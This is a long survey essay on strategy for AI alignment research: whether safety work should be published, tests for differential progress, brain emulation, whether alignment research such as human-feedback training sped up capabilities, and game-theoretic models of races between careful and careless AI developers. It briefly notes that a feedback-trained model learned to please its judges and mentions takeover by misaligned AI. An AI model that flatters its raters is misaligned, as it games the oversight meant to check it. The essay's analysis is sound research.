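Another participant in the discussion had a similar worry about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that follow from what one already knows. Someone who can define pi but hasn't calculated its millionth digit is logically uncertain about that digit. No real AI will have time to work out every consequence of its beliefs, so a good theory of how to reason under logical uncertainty would be useful to an AI with any goal. The participant thought that an AGI might be impossible to engineer without such a theory.

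Dai also thought that the order of the work favoured careless projects. Researchers would have to get most of the way to an AGI before they could start on many of the problems specific to friendliness, and those problems would take much longer than finishing the AGI. A rival who read the half-finished work and skipped the friendliness problems would finish first. The only safe topics he could see were ethics and the study of how philosophy makes progress, and he doubted that spending money would speed up either.

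### The case for publishing anyway

Vladimir Nesov accepted that open research might raise the danger over any given number of years, but he was more concerned with whether anyone would ever build a friendly AI. He argued that a world that has so far avoided catastrophe can still have one later, whereas a friendly AI would make the world permanently safe. He put the chance of never solving friendliness at about 95 per cent if people started work straight away, and 97 per cent if they waited until somebody could copy a human brain into a computer.

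If disaster is almost certain anyway, that is a large improvement. But Nesov's comparison leaves out the ten years of life that everyone alive would lose if the disaster came ten years sooner. The two percentage points are also a guess about the distant future, and another participant thought such guesses too unreliable to justify a more predictable danger in the near term. He wanted all the research to stop until Dai and the others with reservations agreed to it.

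Nesov did not want the research to stay open forever, but he thought a closed project would probably never get started without a period of open work to build up enough theory to attract brilliant young mathematicians. He considered the existing theory worthless, so he saw little for a rival to steal. Dai replied that the Institute would have to stop encouraging open research well before the closed project started. By the time it started, there would be a community of outside researchers whom the Institute might not have enough influence to stop.

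Working in secret from the start also has problems. Muehlhauser hoped to use the kind of security that had mostly worked for the Manhattan Project. Dai answered that stealing information is much easier than protecting it. Soviet spies did steal the project's bomb designs. A very small team with a single private funder might escape notice, but it would have fewer people to catch its mistakes.

### A test for a piece of research

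Both men wanted differential progress, which means advancing safety knowledge more than capabilities. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the related term in his title to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. The term means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, tried to make the idea useful to policymakers outside the small community that had discussed it, and applied it to biotechnology as well as AI.

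For friendly AI, a simple test compares two dates. Suppose safety research needs *S* more years and AGI is *A* years away, so that the research is ready in time if *S* is less than *A*. A new result shortens *S* by *s* years and *A* by *a* years. The margin was *A* − *S*, and it becomes

(*A* − *a*) − (*S* − *s*) = (*A* − *S*) + (*s* − *a*).

The result therefore helps only when *s* is greater than *a*.

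Suppose safety research needs 30 more years and AGI is 25 years away, so safety will be five years late. A paper that saves four years of safety research and brings AGI one year closer would reduce the delay to two years. A second paper like it would put safety one year ahead. A paper that saves one year of safety research and brings AGI four years closer would increase the original delay from five years to eight.

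Because nobody knows either date, the first good paper improves the team's chance of being in time, even though the team would still expect to be two years late. If both dates were certain, the paper would save nobody. Suppose the margin follows a bell curve around the team's best guess of minus five years, with a standard deviation of ten years. The team then has a 31 per cent chance of being in time. The good paper raises this to 42 per cent, and the bad one lowers it to 21 per cent.

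The hard part is estimating *s* and *a*. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) guesses that people have done 10 to 20 per cent of the work on alignment and are not on course to finish in time. On that guess, the work remaining is between four and nine times the work done, so an estimate of *s* could easily be wrong by a factor of two before anyone tries to guess how a single paper changes it.

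The same test applies to recruits. Suppose an extra safety researcher shortens *S* by ten days, and one who moves into capabilities research shortens *A* by only one day, because that field is much bigger. A training programme does more good than harm if fewer than ten in eleven recruits make that move. But recruits' effects differ enormously. One who invents a method that every company adopts might shorten *A* by a year, which would outweigh the work of 36 colleagues who stayed in safety research.

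### Years that extra people cannot replace

Researchers often defend work that advances capabilities by saying that it advances alignment more. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares, who worked at MIRI, rejected most such claims, arguing that the people who make them count the wrong thing.

He imagined that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in separate five-year pieces. That takes five years with 180 people, or ten years with 1,800 people if only a tenth of them do the job correctly, and only half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years of sequential work, and adding people doesn't shorten them.

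Now suppose AGI is 26 years away. The long pieces take 25 years, so if somebody starts on them at once, they will finish a year before AGI arrives. Suppose also that a research programme completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work, which is 90 per cent of the job, but brings AGI two years closer. AGI then arrives after 24 years, a year before the long pieces are finished. In terms of the test, *a* is two and *s* is zero, because the long pieces, not the parallel work, determine when the safety work is finished.

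Soares's argument is strongest for a large field with plenty of people to do the parallel work. With only 20 researchers, that work would take 45 years and would cause the delay. A programme that completed it would reduce *S* from 45 to 25, which far outweighs the two years lost, although safety would still be a year late.

Soares thought that observing how present AI systems behave was fairly easy to divide among many people, but that developing the right concepts for thinking about minds was not. In the worst case, a new generation has to grow up with a half-finished theory before anyone can see what is wrong with it. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats two of his examples, Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, and asks whether researchers could find a way to divide such work. Soares also complained that skilled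 newcomers to alignment usually start in a new direction of their own, so a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time.

Readers of Soares's note raised several objections. One pointed out that AGI may have long sequential steps of its own, in which case work on the parallel part of AGI would hardly bring it closer. The reader suspected that Soares thought few such steps remained, and much of the disagreement depends on how many do. Lost years hurt safety far more than AGI if AGI mostly needs more computing power while safety needs a new theory, but they hurt both if both need new theories.

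Another reader doubted that anyone could tell in advance which work was sequential, since parallel research might show where the deep problems are. He noted that engineering had sped up greatly in wartime. A defender of the note replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew what a solution would involve even in principle.

A third reader thought safety might not need a complete theory. People could learn enough practical craft to make one AI safe, then use that AI to help make the next one safe. This would break the 25-year pieces into shorter ones, but it would work only if the craft stays ahead of the AIs.

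AI agents that do research could also change how much work can be done in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the speed of research is limited by either the total effort available or the means of dividing and coordinating it, whichever is scarcer. Teams of AI agents make it easier to divide and coordinate work. But capabilities researchers can use the same teams, and they will gain more than friendly AI researchers if their work is easier to divide.

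### Smarter researchers

If the theory is too hard to finish in time, people might first make themselves more intelligent. In 2013, Muehlhauser considered the possibility that this would be necessary. Perhaps only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build a friendly AI, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unfriendly one by trial and error, given a few more decades and enough computing power.

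He doubted it. He thought people in the lower range could solve friendliness in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not in a race. If they failed, he expected it would be because they lacked philosophical skill, and he was not confident that this skill rises with IQ above about 140. A commenter replied that he should also ask how often each group would think it had succeeded when it hadn't. More intelligent people might be less likely to make that mistake, even if both groups could eventually find the answer.

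Muehlhauser's main worry was that everyone would want enhancement technology. It would speed up science and economic growth in general, and he leaned towards thinking a slower-growing world had a better chance of getting a friendly AI. He thought it would be very hard to restrict the technology to safety researchers, unless the method had a drawback so bad that only dedicated people would accept it, such as a 10 per cent risk of cancer.

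One reader of Soares's note was more hopeful, arguing that a supply of geniuses would help safety more than capabilities because alignment seemed to need great intelligence, while AGI seemed to need mostly larger versions of existing systems. The reader thought there could be highly enhanced adults in 30 years. When Dai again argued in 2025 for delaying AI while people became more intelligent, he faced the objection that more geniuses would speed up both capabilities and safety. They would, but under the test this matters only if they speed up capabilities by as much as safety. That could happen if AI companies drew them into capabilities work with higher salaries, which the companies could certainly offer.

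The larger difficulty is that enhancing human minds over thirty years won't help if AGI is five years away, unless something else delays AGI. According to a commenter on *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, MIRI now thinks most of the slim hope for humanity's survival lies in nobody building a superhuman AI until much wiser and more intelligent researchers exist. The commenter expected that to take centuries unless improving human minds proves easier than most people think.

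### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is another name for uploading, which Yudkowsky had considered in 2000. The copied mind would start with human values, so nobody would have to define them. It might also run very fast. At a thousand times human speed, it would do 25 years of one person's research in about nine days.

According to Shulman, almost everyone at a workshop held after one of the Institute's conferences, including Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, hoped that emulation would come before AGI. The exceptions were people trying to build an AGI without working on friendliness. A later workshop report put humanity's chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 per cent if an AI designed from scratch came first. Dai and Nesov both thought this estimate was too optimistic.

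Nesov and Dai disagreed about what emulation would change. Nesov accepted that a project far ahead in emulation could in theory spend thousands of subjective years on friendliness. Without emulation, he thought researchers had 150 years at most, and more probably 50 to 80. But he expected careless projects to get emulations too, and he saw no reason why the friendly project should get more of them than everyone else combined. Dai thought that race would at least be fairer, and that anyone with a clear lead in emulation would already be powerful enough not to need to hurry on to AGI. Nesov answered that people might hurry anyway, out of stupidity.

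The path to emulation may be the more serious problem. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* (2026) accepts that a complete emulation would be very valuable, but argues that researchers will learn to copy parts of the brain long before they can copy a person. AI companies could use those parts. If so, solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the emulation problem makes the world more dangerous. In terms of the test, *a* grows throughout the project, while *s* stays at zero until the end.

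Researchers might use machine learning to fill in whatever they can't observe in the brain. The resulting emulation might be indistinguishable from a person for 30 seconds, then slowly become alien as its artificial parts learned in ways no human brain does. It would lose the human values that made emulation attractive. The essay also considers a single secret project that publishes nothing until it succeeds, but argues it is implausible that such a large, long effort would never leak.

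One reader mostly agreed with *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default*, but he thought some projects in connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells, would do more good than harm. A map of these connections does not necessarily show how the brain learns, which is the knowledge an AI company would most want.

Emulation is also far behind AI. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) counts fewer than 500 people working on it worldwide. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) concludes that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. It very roughly estimates that investing $100 million would reduce existential risk by about three in a million (0.3 basis points per billion dollars). Most of that benefit depends on a worldwide moratorium on AI that lasts long enough for emulation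 to mature.

### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

Dai's fear about decision theory has not come true so far, because AI companies have had little use for the Institute's theorems. A mathematician who contributed some of the early results said in 2026 that the field had little connection with the AIs people were building. For those systems, both *s* and *a* are close to zero. That could change, since people may take decades to find a use for a theory. Another reader pointed out that AI researchers arguably got the idea of reward, which much of modern AI training depends on, from the mathematics of expected utility.

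The charge is much stronger against researchers who worked on real systems. Ngo (2026), a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in his retrospective *What just happened?* that people who wanted to make AI safe had played a major part in making it more capable. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and the AI learns to give answers they would rate highly. Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers developed it as a step towards supervising AIs whose work people can't easily check. It also turned language models into useful products. In one comparison at OpenAI, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size.

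That comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because the smaller model had learned to please the people who judged it. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo disagreed, and Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has also said that a real chatbot needed human feedback. If Christiano is right, *a* was small for this research, but if Hassabis is right it may have been large, since ChatGPT brought many billions of dollars into AI.

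Ngo also describes how recruits drifted toward capabilities work. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the WebGPT project, which let a language model search the internet, partly because a model that could look things up might be more honest. ChatGPT, which one researcher described as "WebGPT minus the Web", inherited much of the project's code. The work counted as both safety and capabilities research, so nobody had to abandon one for the other.

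It may be hard to do research on friendly AI without bringing unfriendly AI closer. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that anyone who understood in detail how a language model works would find it full of hacks and coincidences. A researcher who understood these well enough to make the model safer could probably also make it more capable.

Some researchers went further and argued that faster progress now would be safer, because using up the easy improvements early would leave fewer to cause a sudden jump later. Ngo objected that each person who argued this relied on some other shortage, such as of chips or money, to slow AI down, while others were using the same argument to relieve that shortage. Progress also compounds, so an early improvement usually helps people make the next one sooner. In the test's terms, these researchers were claiming that *a*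 was negative, and they had little evidence for it.

Several readers replied that the retrospective doesn't estimate what would have happened without alignment research, which it would need to do to show that the research did more for capabilities than for safety. Other people might have found the same methods soon afterwards, and there is a little evidence that they would have. A researcher in a Prague group that studies complex systems said that in early 2023 his colleagues had discussed ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts, and had deliberately published none of these ideas. AI companies soon built such systems anyway. The group's silence may have delayed them, but nobody can say by how much, and meanwhile the group struggled to keep staff and raise money.

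The head of Anthropic's team for supervising advanced AI asked Ngo to count the benefits too. Current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They usually reason in words people can read, and they can help with work that has no simple right answer, such as investigating another AI's behaviour. He thought safety research deserved some of the credit. He also thought almost any success in alignment would make AI easier to sell, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults.

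Ngo answered that much of this was luck and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. That is fair, but it weakens any claim that *a* exceeded *s*, which also depends on knowing what would have happened otherwise. He was confident only that people who bring about the opposite of their stated goal should not have great power. He did not claim to be sure that faster progress had been bad for the world. His history supports the more modest conclusion about power better than it supports an estimate of *s* and *a*.

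Another reply was that the outcome may have been unavoidable, because advancing capabilities was easier than advancing alignment, and anyone who persuades the world that AGI matters will persuade some people to race for it. Karnofsky explains this race on his blog, Cold Takes. The claim that AI could be enormously powerful is easier to understand than the claim that its makers could lose control of it, so people often accept only the first and decide that the right people must build it before the wrong people do.

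*Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026) asks what else these researchers could have done. They might have pressed the leading companies to agree on a point at which all would stop. But according to the essay, they probably had too few allies inside the companies, and any agreement would have had to bind later competitors who did not share their fears. Convincing outsiders of the danger was also very hard before there were capable AIs to experiment on.

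Keeping quiet would have kept some people from joining the race to build AGI, but it would have left governments and the public with no reason to restrain the others. A campaign for a pause runs the same risk as a research programme, because campaigners have to tell people how powerful AGI would be to persuade them not to build it.

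## 2013–2026: Mathematical models of a race between careful and careless teams

A safety-minded team can bring the danger closer by publishing and recruiting. It may also do so just by entering the race, if the other teams respond by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that response. Every team in the model adjusts to the others, whereas the timing calculation prompted by Yvain's question in 2008 assumed that rivals launched at a fixed rate whatever the careful team did.

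### Capability, safety and enmity

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* for building AI, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ. Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster.

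Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, but if *e* is 1, they consider a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

The larger µ is, the more ability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution makes up only a tenth of the gap between the least and most capable teams. If µ is 0.1, a team that drops a tenth of its precautions makes up the whole gap.

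The model assumes that teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own level of safety while the others keep theirs. The result depends on what the teams know.

**Nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own.** Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

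*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that is more than 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, each chooses *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

**When each team knows only its own capability**, *c*, the same kind of balance gives a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), which is *c*/2 in the two-team example. Less capable teams cut more corners, but the most capable team still wins. The better of two teams has an average capability of 2/3, so its average safety is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent.

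**Every team knows every other team's capability.** Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth just under *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses Δ/*e*. In the two-team example, the average gap is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is again 67 per cent. If the gap is only 0.1, the chance is 90 per cent.

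Putting other values into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Weight of capability µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Reducing enmity or giving capability more weight never raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

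The teams would all prefer to escape this race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a formula for each team's expected payoff. In the two-team example with full knowledge, each team expects 1/6, but would expect 1/2 if both could commit to complete safety.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

A team that knows nothing must choose one level of precautions for every situation, including those in which it is far ahead and cutting corners would add danger without helping it win. Once it knows where it stands, it can cut corners exactly when that is likely to change who wins. In the two-team example, knowing its own capability makes the strongest possible team no safer and every weaker team less safe.

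Knowing every team's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the model's other parameters. When µ is large, a team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. If teams know each other's capabilities, the winner takes big risks whenever the second team is close behind. This is why the risk in the fourth row of the table is 1 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 10 per cent when they know everyone's.

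*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports a later result by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk compared with keeping them secret. The exception is a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also found that hidden progress makes a mutual pause harder to keep. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance at every moment, and can pause and restart. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the leader pauses once its capability is a certain distance ahead of safety knowledge. In between, either pattern can be an equilibrium. If firms can hide new capabilities until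 they deploy them, a firm that breaks a mutual pause can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

The two models give different results because they let teams use information differently. In the 2013 model, teams choose once, so they can use information only to decide how many corners to cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, so they can also use it to notice cheating and respond. The later model is the better guide on this point because real developers can change course many times. It also shows that profit-seeking firms do not always have to race, even without a government to stop them.

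### What publishing does to the race

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers a different kind of openness, in which developers publish their methods as well as their progress. If everybody has the same algorithms, teams differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can build something close to the best AI. In the terms of the 2013 model, µ and the gaps between teams shrink.

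This would remove two options that a careful leader might need: pausing, and accepting a worse product for a while. Suppose a team can add part of the safety work only after the rest of the AI is finished, and this takes six months. A leader with a year's advantage can pause that long and stay first, but a leader with a month's advantage loses first place to somebody less careful. Similarly, if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a team with a long lead can use it. A larger group of close competitors is also more likely to include one that will go ahead without safeguards, and it has more trouble reaching an agreement.

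Openness might also help, because it makes a small group less likely to control the future. Reducing that risk was one of the original reasons for founding OpenAI. Some people hoped that many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubted this, because open development would encourage teams to copy the same design, and every copy might have the same flaw.

He thought it was plausibly good to be open about safety methods and a project's goals, and he wanted outsiders to be able to help with safety work and supervise a project's plans. For a small team, this means applying differential progress to what it publishes. This is difficult because, as with human feedback, one technique may make AI both safer and more capable.

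Openness would also improve a small team's chance of winning, whether the team is careful or careless. Large projects have a disproportionate advantage when each project has to make all its own discoveries. If everyone instead shares a body of knowledge and the winner adds one last idea, a project's chance of winning might be roughly proportional to its size.

### When unsafe play spreads

The models described so far assume that teams work out their best move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked what would happen if developers instead copied whoever was doing well.

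In the game, two developers compete over many rounds, each choosing SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. Playing SAFE takes a fixed amount off a developer's payoff for the round and moves it forward at speed 1. Playing UNSAFE avoids that deduction and moves it forward at a higher speed, *v*. Each round brings a small benefit, which the two share in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a large prize. If a developer plays UNSAFE, others may find out, and then it earns nothing from that round. A developer who always plays UNSAFE also has a chance *h* of suffering a setback and losing everything, and one who plays UNSAFE half the time has half that chance.

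Some developers always play SAFE and some always play UNSAFE. Others start SAFE and then copy their opponent's last move.

When the finish is near, the prize outweighs all other payoffs. Payoffs here are in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds safe development takes. Two SAFE players tie and get 1/2 each. Two UNSAFE players also tie, but they finish *v* times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *h*, so each gets (1 − *h*)*v*/2 on average. An UNSAFE player facing a SAFE one gets (1 − *h*)*v* on average, and the SAFE player gets nothing.

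Everyone is better off if all play SAFE when 1/2 is more than (1 − *h*)*v*/2, which means

*h* > 1 − 1/*v*.

But SAFE play spreads by imitation only if it does better on average against an even mixture of both types. That requires 1/2 + 0 to be more than (1 − *h*)*v* + (1 − *h*)*v*/2, or

*h* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

Between these two limits, UNSAFE play takes over even though it leaves everyone worse off. If UNSAFE play is one and a half times as fast, the limits are 33 and 78 per cent. With a 60 per cent chance of a setback, two SAFE players get 0.5 each and two UNSAFE players get 0.3 each, but an UNSAFE player facing a SAFE one gets 0.6, so the first developer to cut corners gains and the others follow.

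The upper limit rises with more developers, because each race is more likely to include somebody who cuts corners and wins. The chance of being caught cutting corners hardly matters in a short race, because losing one round's income is trivial compared with the prize. In a long race that income matters more, so a high chance of being caught keeps developers careful. A small group that can't win could still help by making careless work easier to detect, but this has little effect near the end of the race.

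Below the lower limit, the model favours UNSAFE play, because the players gain more from finishing early than they lose through setbacks. With *v* at 1.5, it would do so even at a 30 per cent chance of disaster. This is reasonable if a disaster means a company loses its investment, but absurd if it means everybody dies. Han and colleagues found that the results for short races also hold when the racers share the setback, but the model still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

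Who competes with whom also matters. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the same game on networks in which developers compete only with their neighbours. Giving everyone the same number of neighbours changed little, but unsafe play became much less common when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. They suggested that regulators might influence a whole industry through a small number of its members. A small team with limited time to persuade people could likewise focus on a few developers.

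### People playing the game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game for money. Of the 471 participants they recruited online, 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. Each player ran a company racing one other company for at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, and unsafe development 1.5 steps. The player with more steps at the end won a prize worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

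Only a player who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback, which meant losing all earnings from the game. If that player had always chosen Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The chance was proportionally lower for a player who had chosen Unsafe less often.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but participants chose Unsafe 56.4 and 55.8 per cent of the time, a negligible difference (0.03 standard deviations). In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the figure was 64.0 per cent, about a third of a standard deviation higher. They also expected people who liked gambling to choose Unsafe more often, but found no sign of it.

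The prize explains much of this recklessness. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 per cent. Two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each, with 100 points worth £2. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 6.8 points. But a player who chooses Unsafe once, against an opponent who always chooses Safe, wins the whole prize at a 10 per cent risk and can expect about 99 points.

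The finding in the title came from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, and the evidence for it is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was barely significant and lost significance when they left out each participant's first choice. For someone who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being behind lowered the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that averaged over these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

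The opponent's behaviour mattered more consistently. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han cautioned that none of these figures establishes cause and effect. Still, the opponent's last move is the best-supported influence in the data, which suggests that a team worried about provoking its rivals should pay as much attention to looking careful as to staying behind them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models as players, extends it to more than two companies, and finds that the models follow more extreme policies than people do.

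The experiment can't show how a laboratory's directors would behave with billions of dollars at stake. A careless winner in the experiment also risked only its own money.

### A race with a shared catastrophe

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them. The race runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. Going slower gives safety research more time to make each later stage less dangerous, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a year's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.

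With three laboratories, saving a month is worth 2.75 per cent of a laboratory's expected payoff, with 0.25 coming from getting the money sooner and 2.5 from a better chance at the prize. Because the laboratory bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, it will accept another month's delay only if this cuts the total hazard by 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points. If one rule slowed all three equally, nobody would gain or lose a lead, and a cut of 0.25 points would be enough.

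| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four laboratories racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three under a common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest until three racing laboratories matched them, so the model's figures are not forecasts. The model adds the comparison with the common rule. When he started from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the rule lowered it to about 4 per cent, a benefit of 21 percentage points rather than 69. The common rule is close to a complete pause, since it leaves 0.06 per cent of computing power for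 capabilities research.

One laboratory acting alone achieves much less. If one of the three adopts the common rule's pace, the others slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That 18-point reduction would still be very large, but it is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Gan also found that complete openness would slow the laboratories to the pace of the common rule, which seems to contradict Bostrom. Gan assumes that every laboratory publishes every capability finding immediately, so nobody can get ahead. Bostrom considered teams that share most of what they know but can still race privately for the last step. Real publication is closer to Bostrom's case, because companies publish late and withhold some results.

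### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) criticize the reasoning that starts such races, mainly the view that a government must build AGI before a hostile country does. That view assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who controls it, and that someone else is already racing or soon will be.

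They argue that even someone who accepts all this underestimates the danger. Solving alignment would prevent a takeover by a misaligned AI, but the winner could still misuse an obedient one, a frightened rival could start a war before the winner finishes, and people could gradually hand power to AI because their competitors do. Preventing these disasters takes laws, treaties and public debate, which are harder to speed up than a research programme.

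Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous AI protects people only if somebody can then stop its release. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or get help from it, before the next replaces it.

The prize may also be smaller than it looks. Like Hanson, the two philosophers doubt the leader would get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, because other countries can steal the AI, imitate it or sabotage the data centre.

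Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the argument with payoffs. If neither side races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Supporters of racing might give each side 2 if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1. With this change alone, racing is still the better choice whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). Their conclusion also requires either that a shared race is worse than being dominated, with a payoff below 0, or that each side's choice affects what its rival does. They mention the first possibility because extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. They think the second is true and makes cooperation worth seeking. They remain unsure whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will.

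Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the argument to the United States and China. If the United States races to build superintelligence, the result might be a Chinese victory, a war or the loss of human control. They write that China does not yet appear determined to race. If they are right, an American effort to beat China could cause China to start racing.

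A team that wants to build AI for safety's sake may not care about dominating anyone. It can reply, using the familiar comparison of *f* and *w*, that a less dangerous winner lowers the total risk if others will build AGI anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave some doubt about the case where rivals are certain to race, so this reply may hold there. Its strength depends on the team's chance of winning and on how the others respond.

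### What a small, careful, slow team would change

Suppose the existing teams' AI would turn out well with probability *y* and the newcomer's with a higher probability, *x*. The newcomer has a chance *p* of finishing first, but its arrival makes the others cut corners, which lowers their *y* by *d*. The overall chance of a good outcome changes from *y* to *px* + (1 − *p*)(*y* − *d*). Entry therefore helps only if

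*d* < *p*(*x* − *y*)/(1 − *p*).

Suppose the newcomer is twice as safe as the others, with *x* at 80 per cent and *y* at 40 per cent. If it has a 5 per cent chance of winning, its entry does good as long as the others' safety falls by less than 2.1 percentage points. With a 1 per cent chance, the limit is 0.4 points. A team that is unlikely to win can therefore do harm by making its rivals even slightly less safe, however safe its own design is.

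Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a team that refuses on principle to cut corners, but the outcome can be worked out from their rules. When nobody knows anyone's capability and both *e* and µ are 1, two ordinary teams face a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and an ordinary third team raises this to 67 per cent. If the third team is just as capable but insists on complete safety, it wins about 4 per cent of the time, while the other two lower their safety from 50 to 48 per cent. These effects almost exactly cancel, leaving the chance of disaster at 50 per cent. If the careful newcomer can never be more than half as capable as the strongest possible rival, it cannot win at all, and well-informed rivals would ignore it.

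Suppose nobody enters, but one of the two original teams publicly commits to complete safety. Its rival, choosing safety *s*, wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2, so it does best when *s*(1 − *s*²/2) is largest, at about 0.82. The rival can be more careful because it no longer has to keep up with a team that cuts corners. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to 12 per cent. If the rival doesn't learn of the commitment and stays at 0.5, the chance falls only to 44 per cent.

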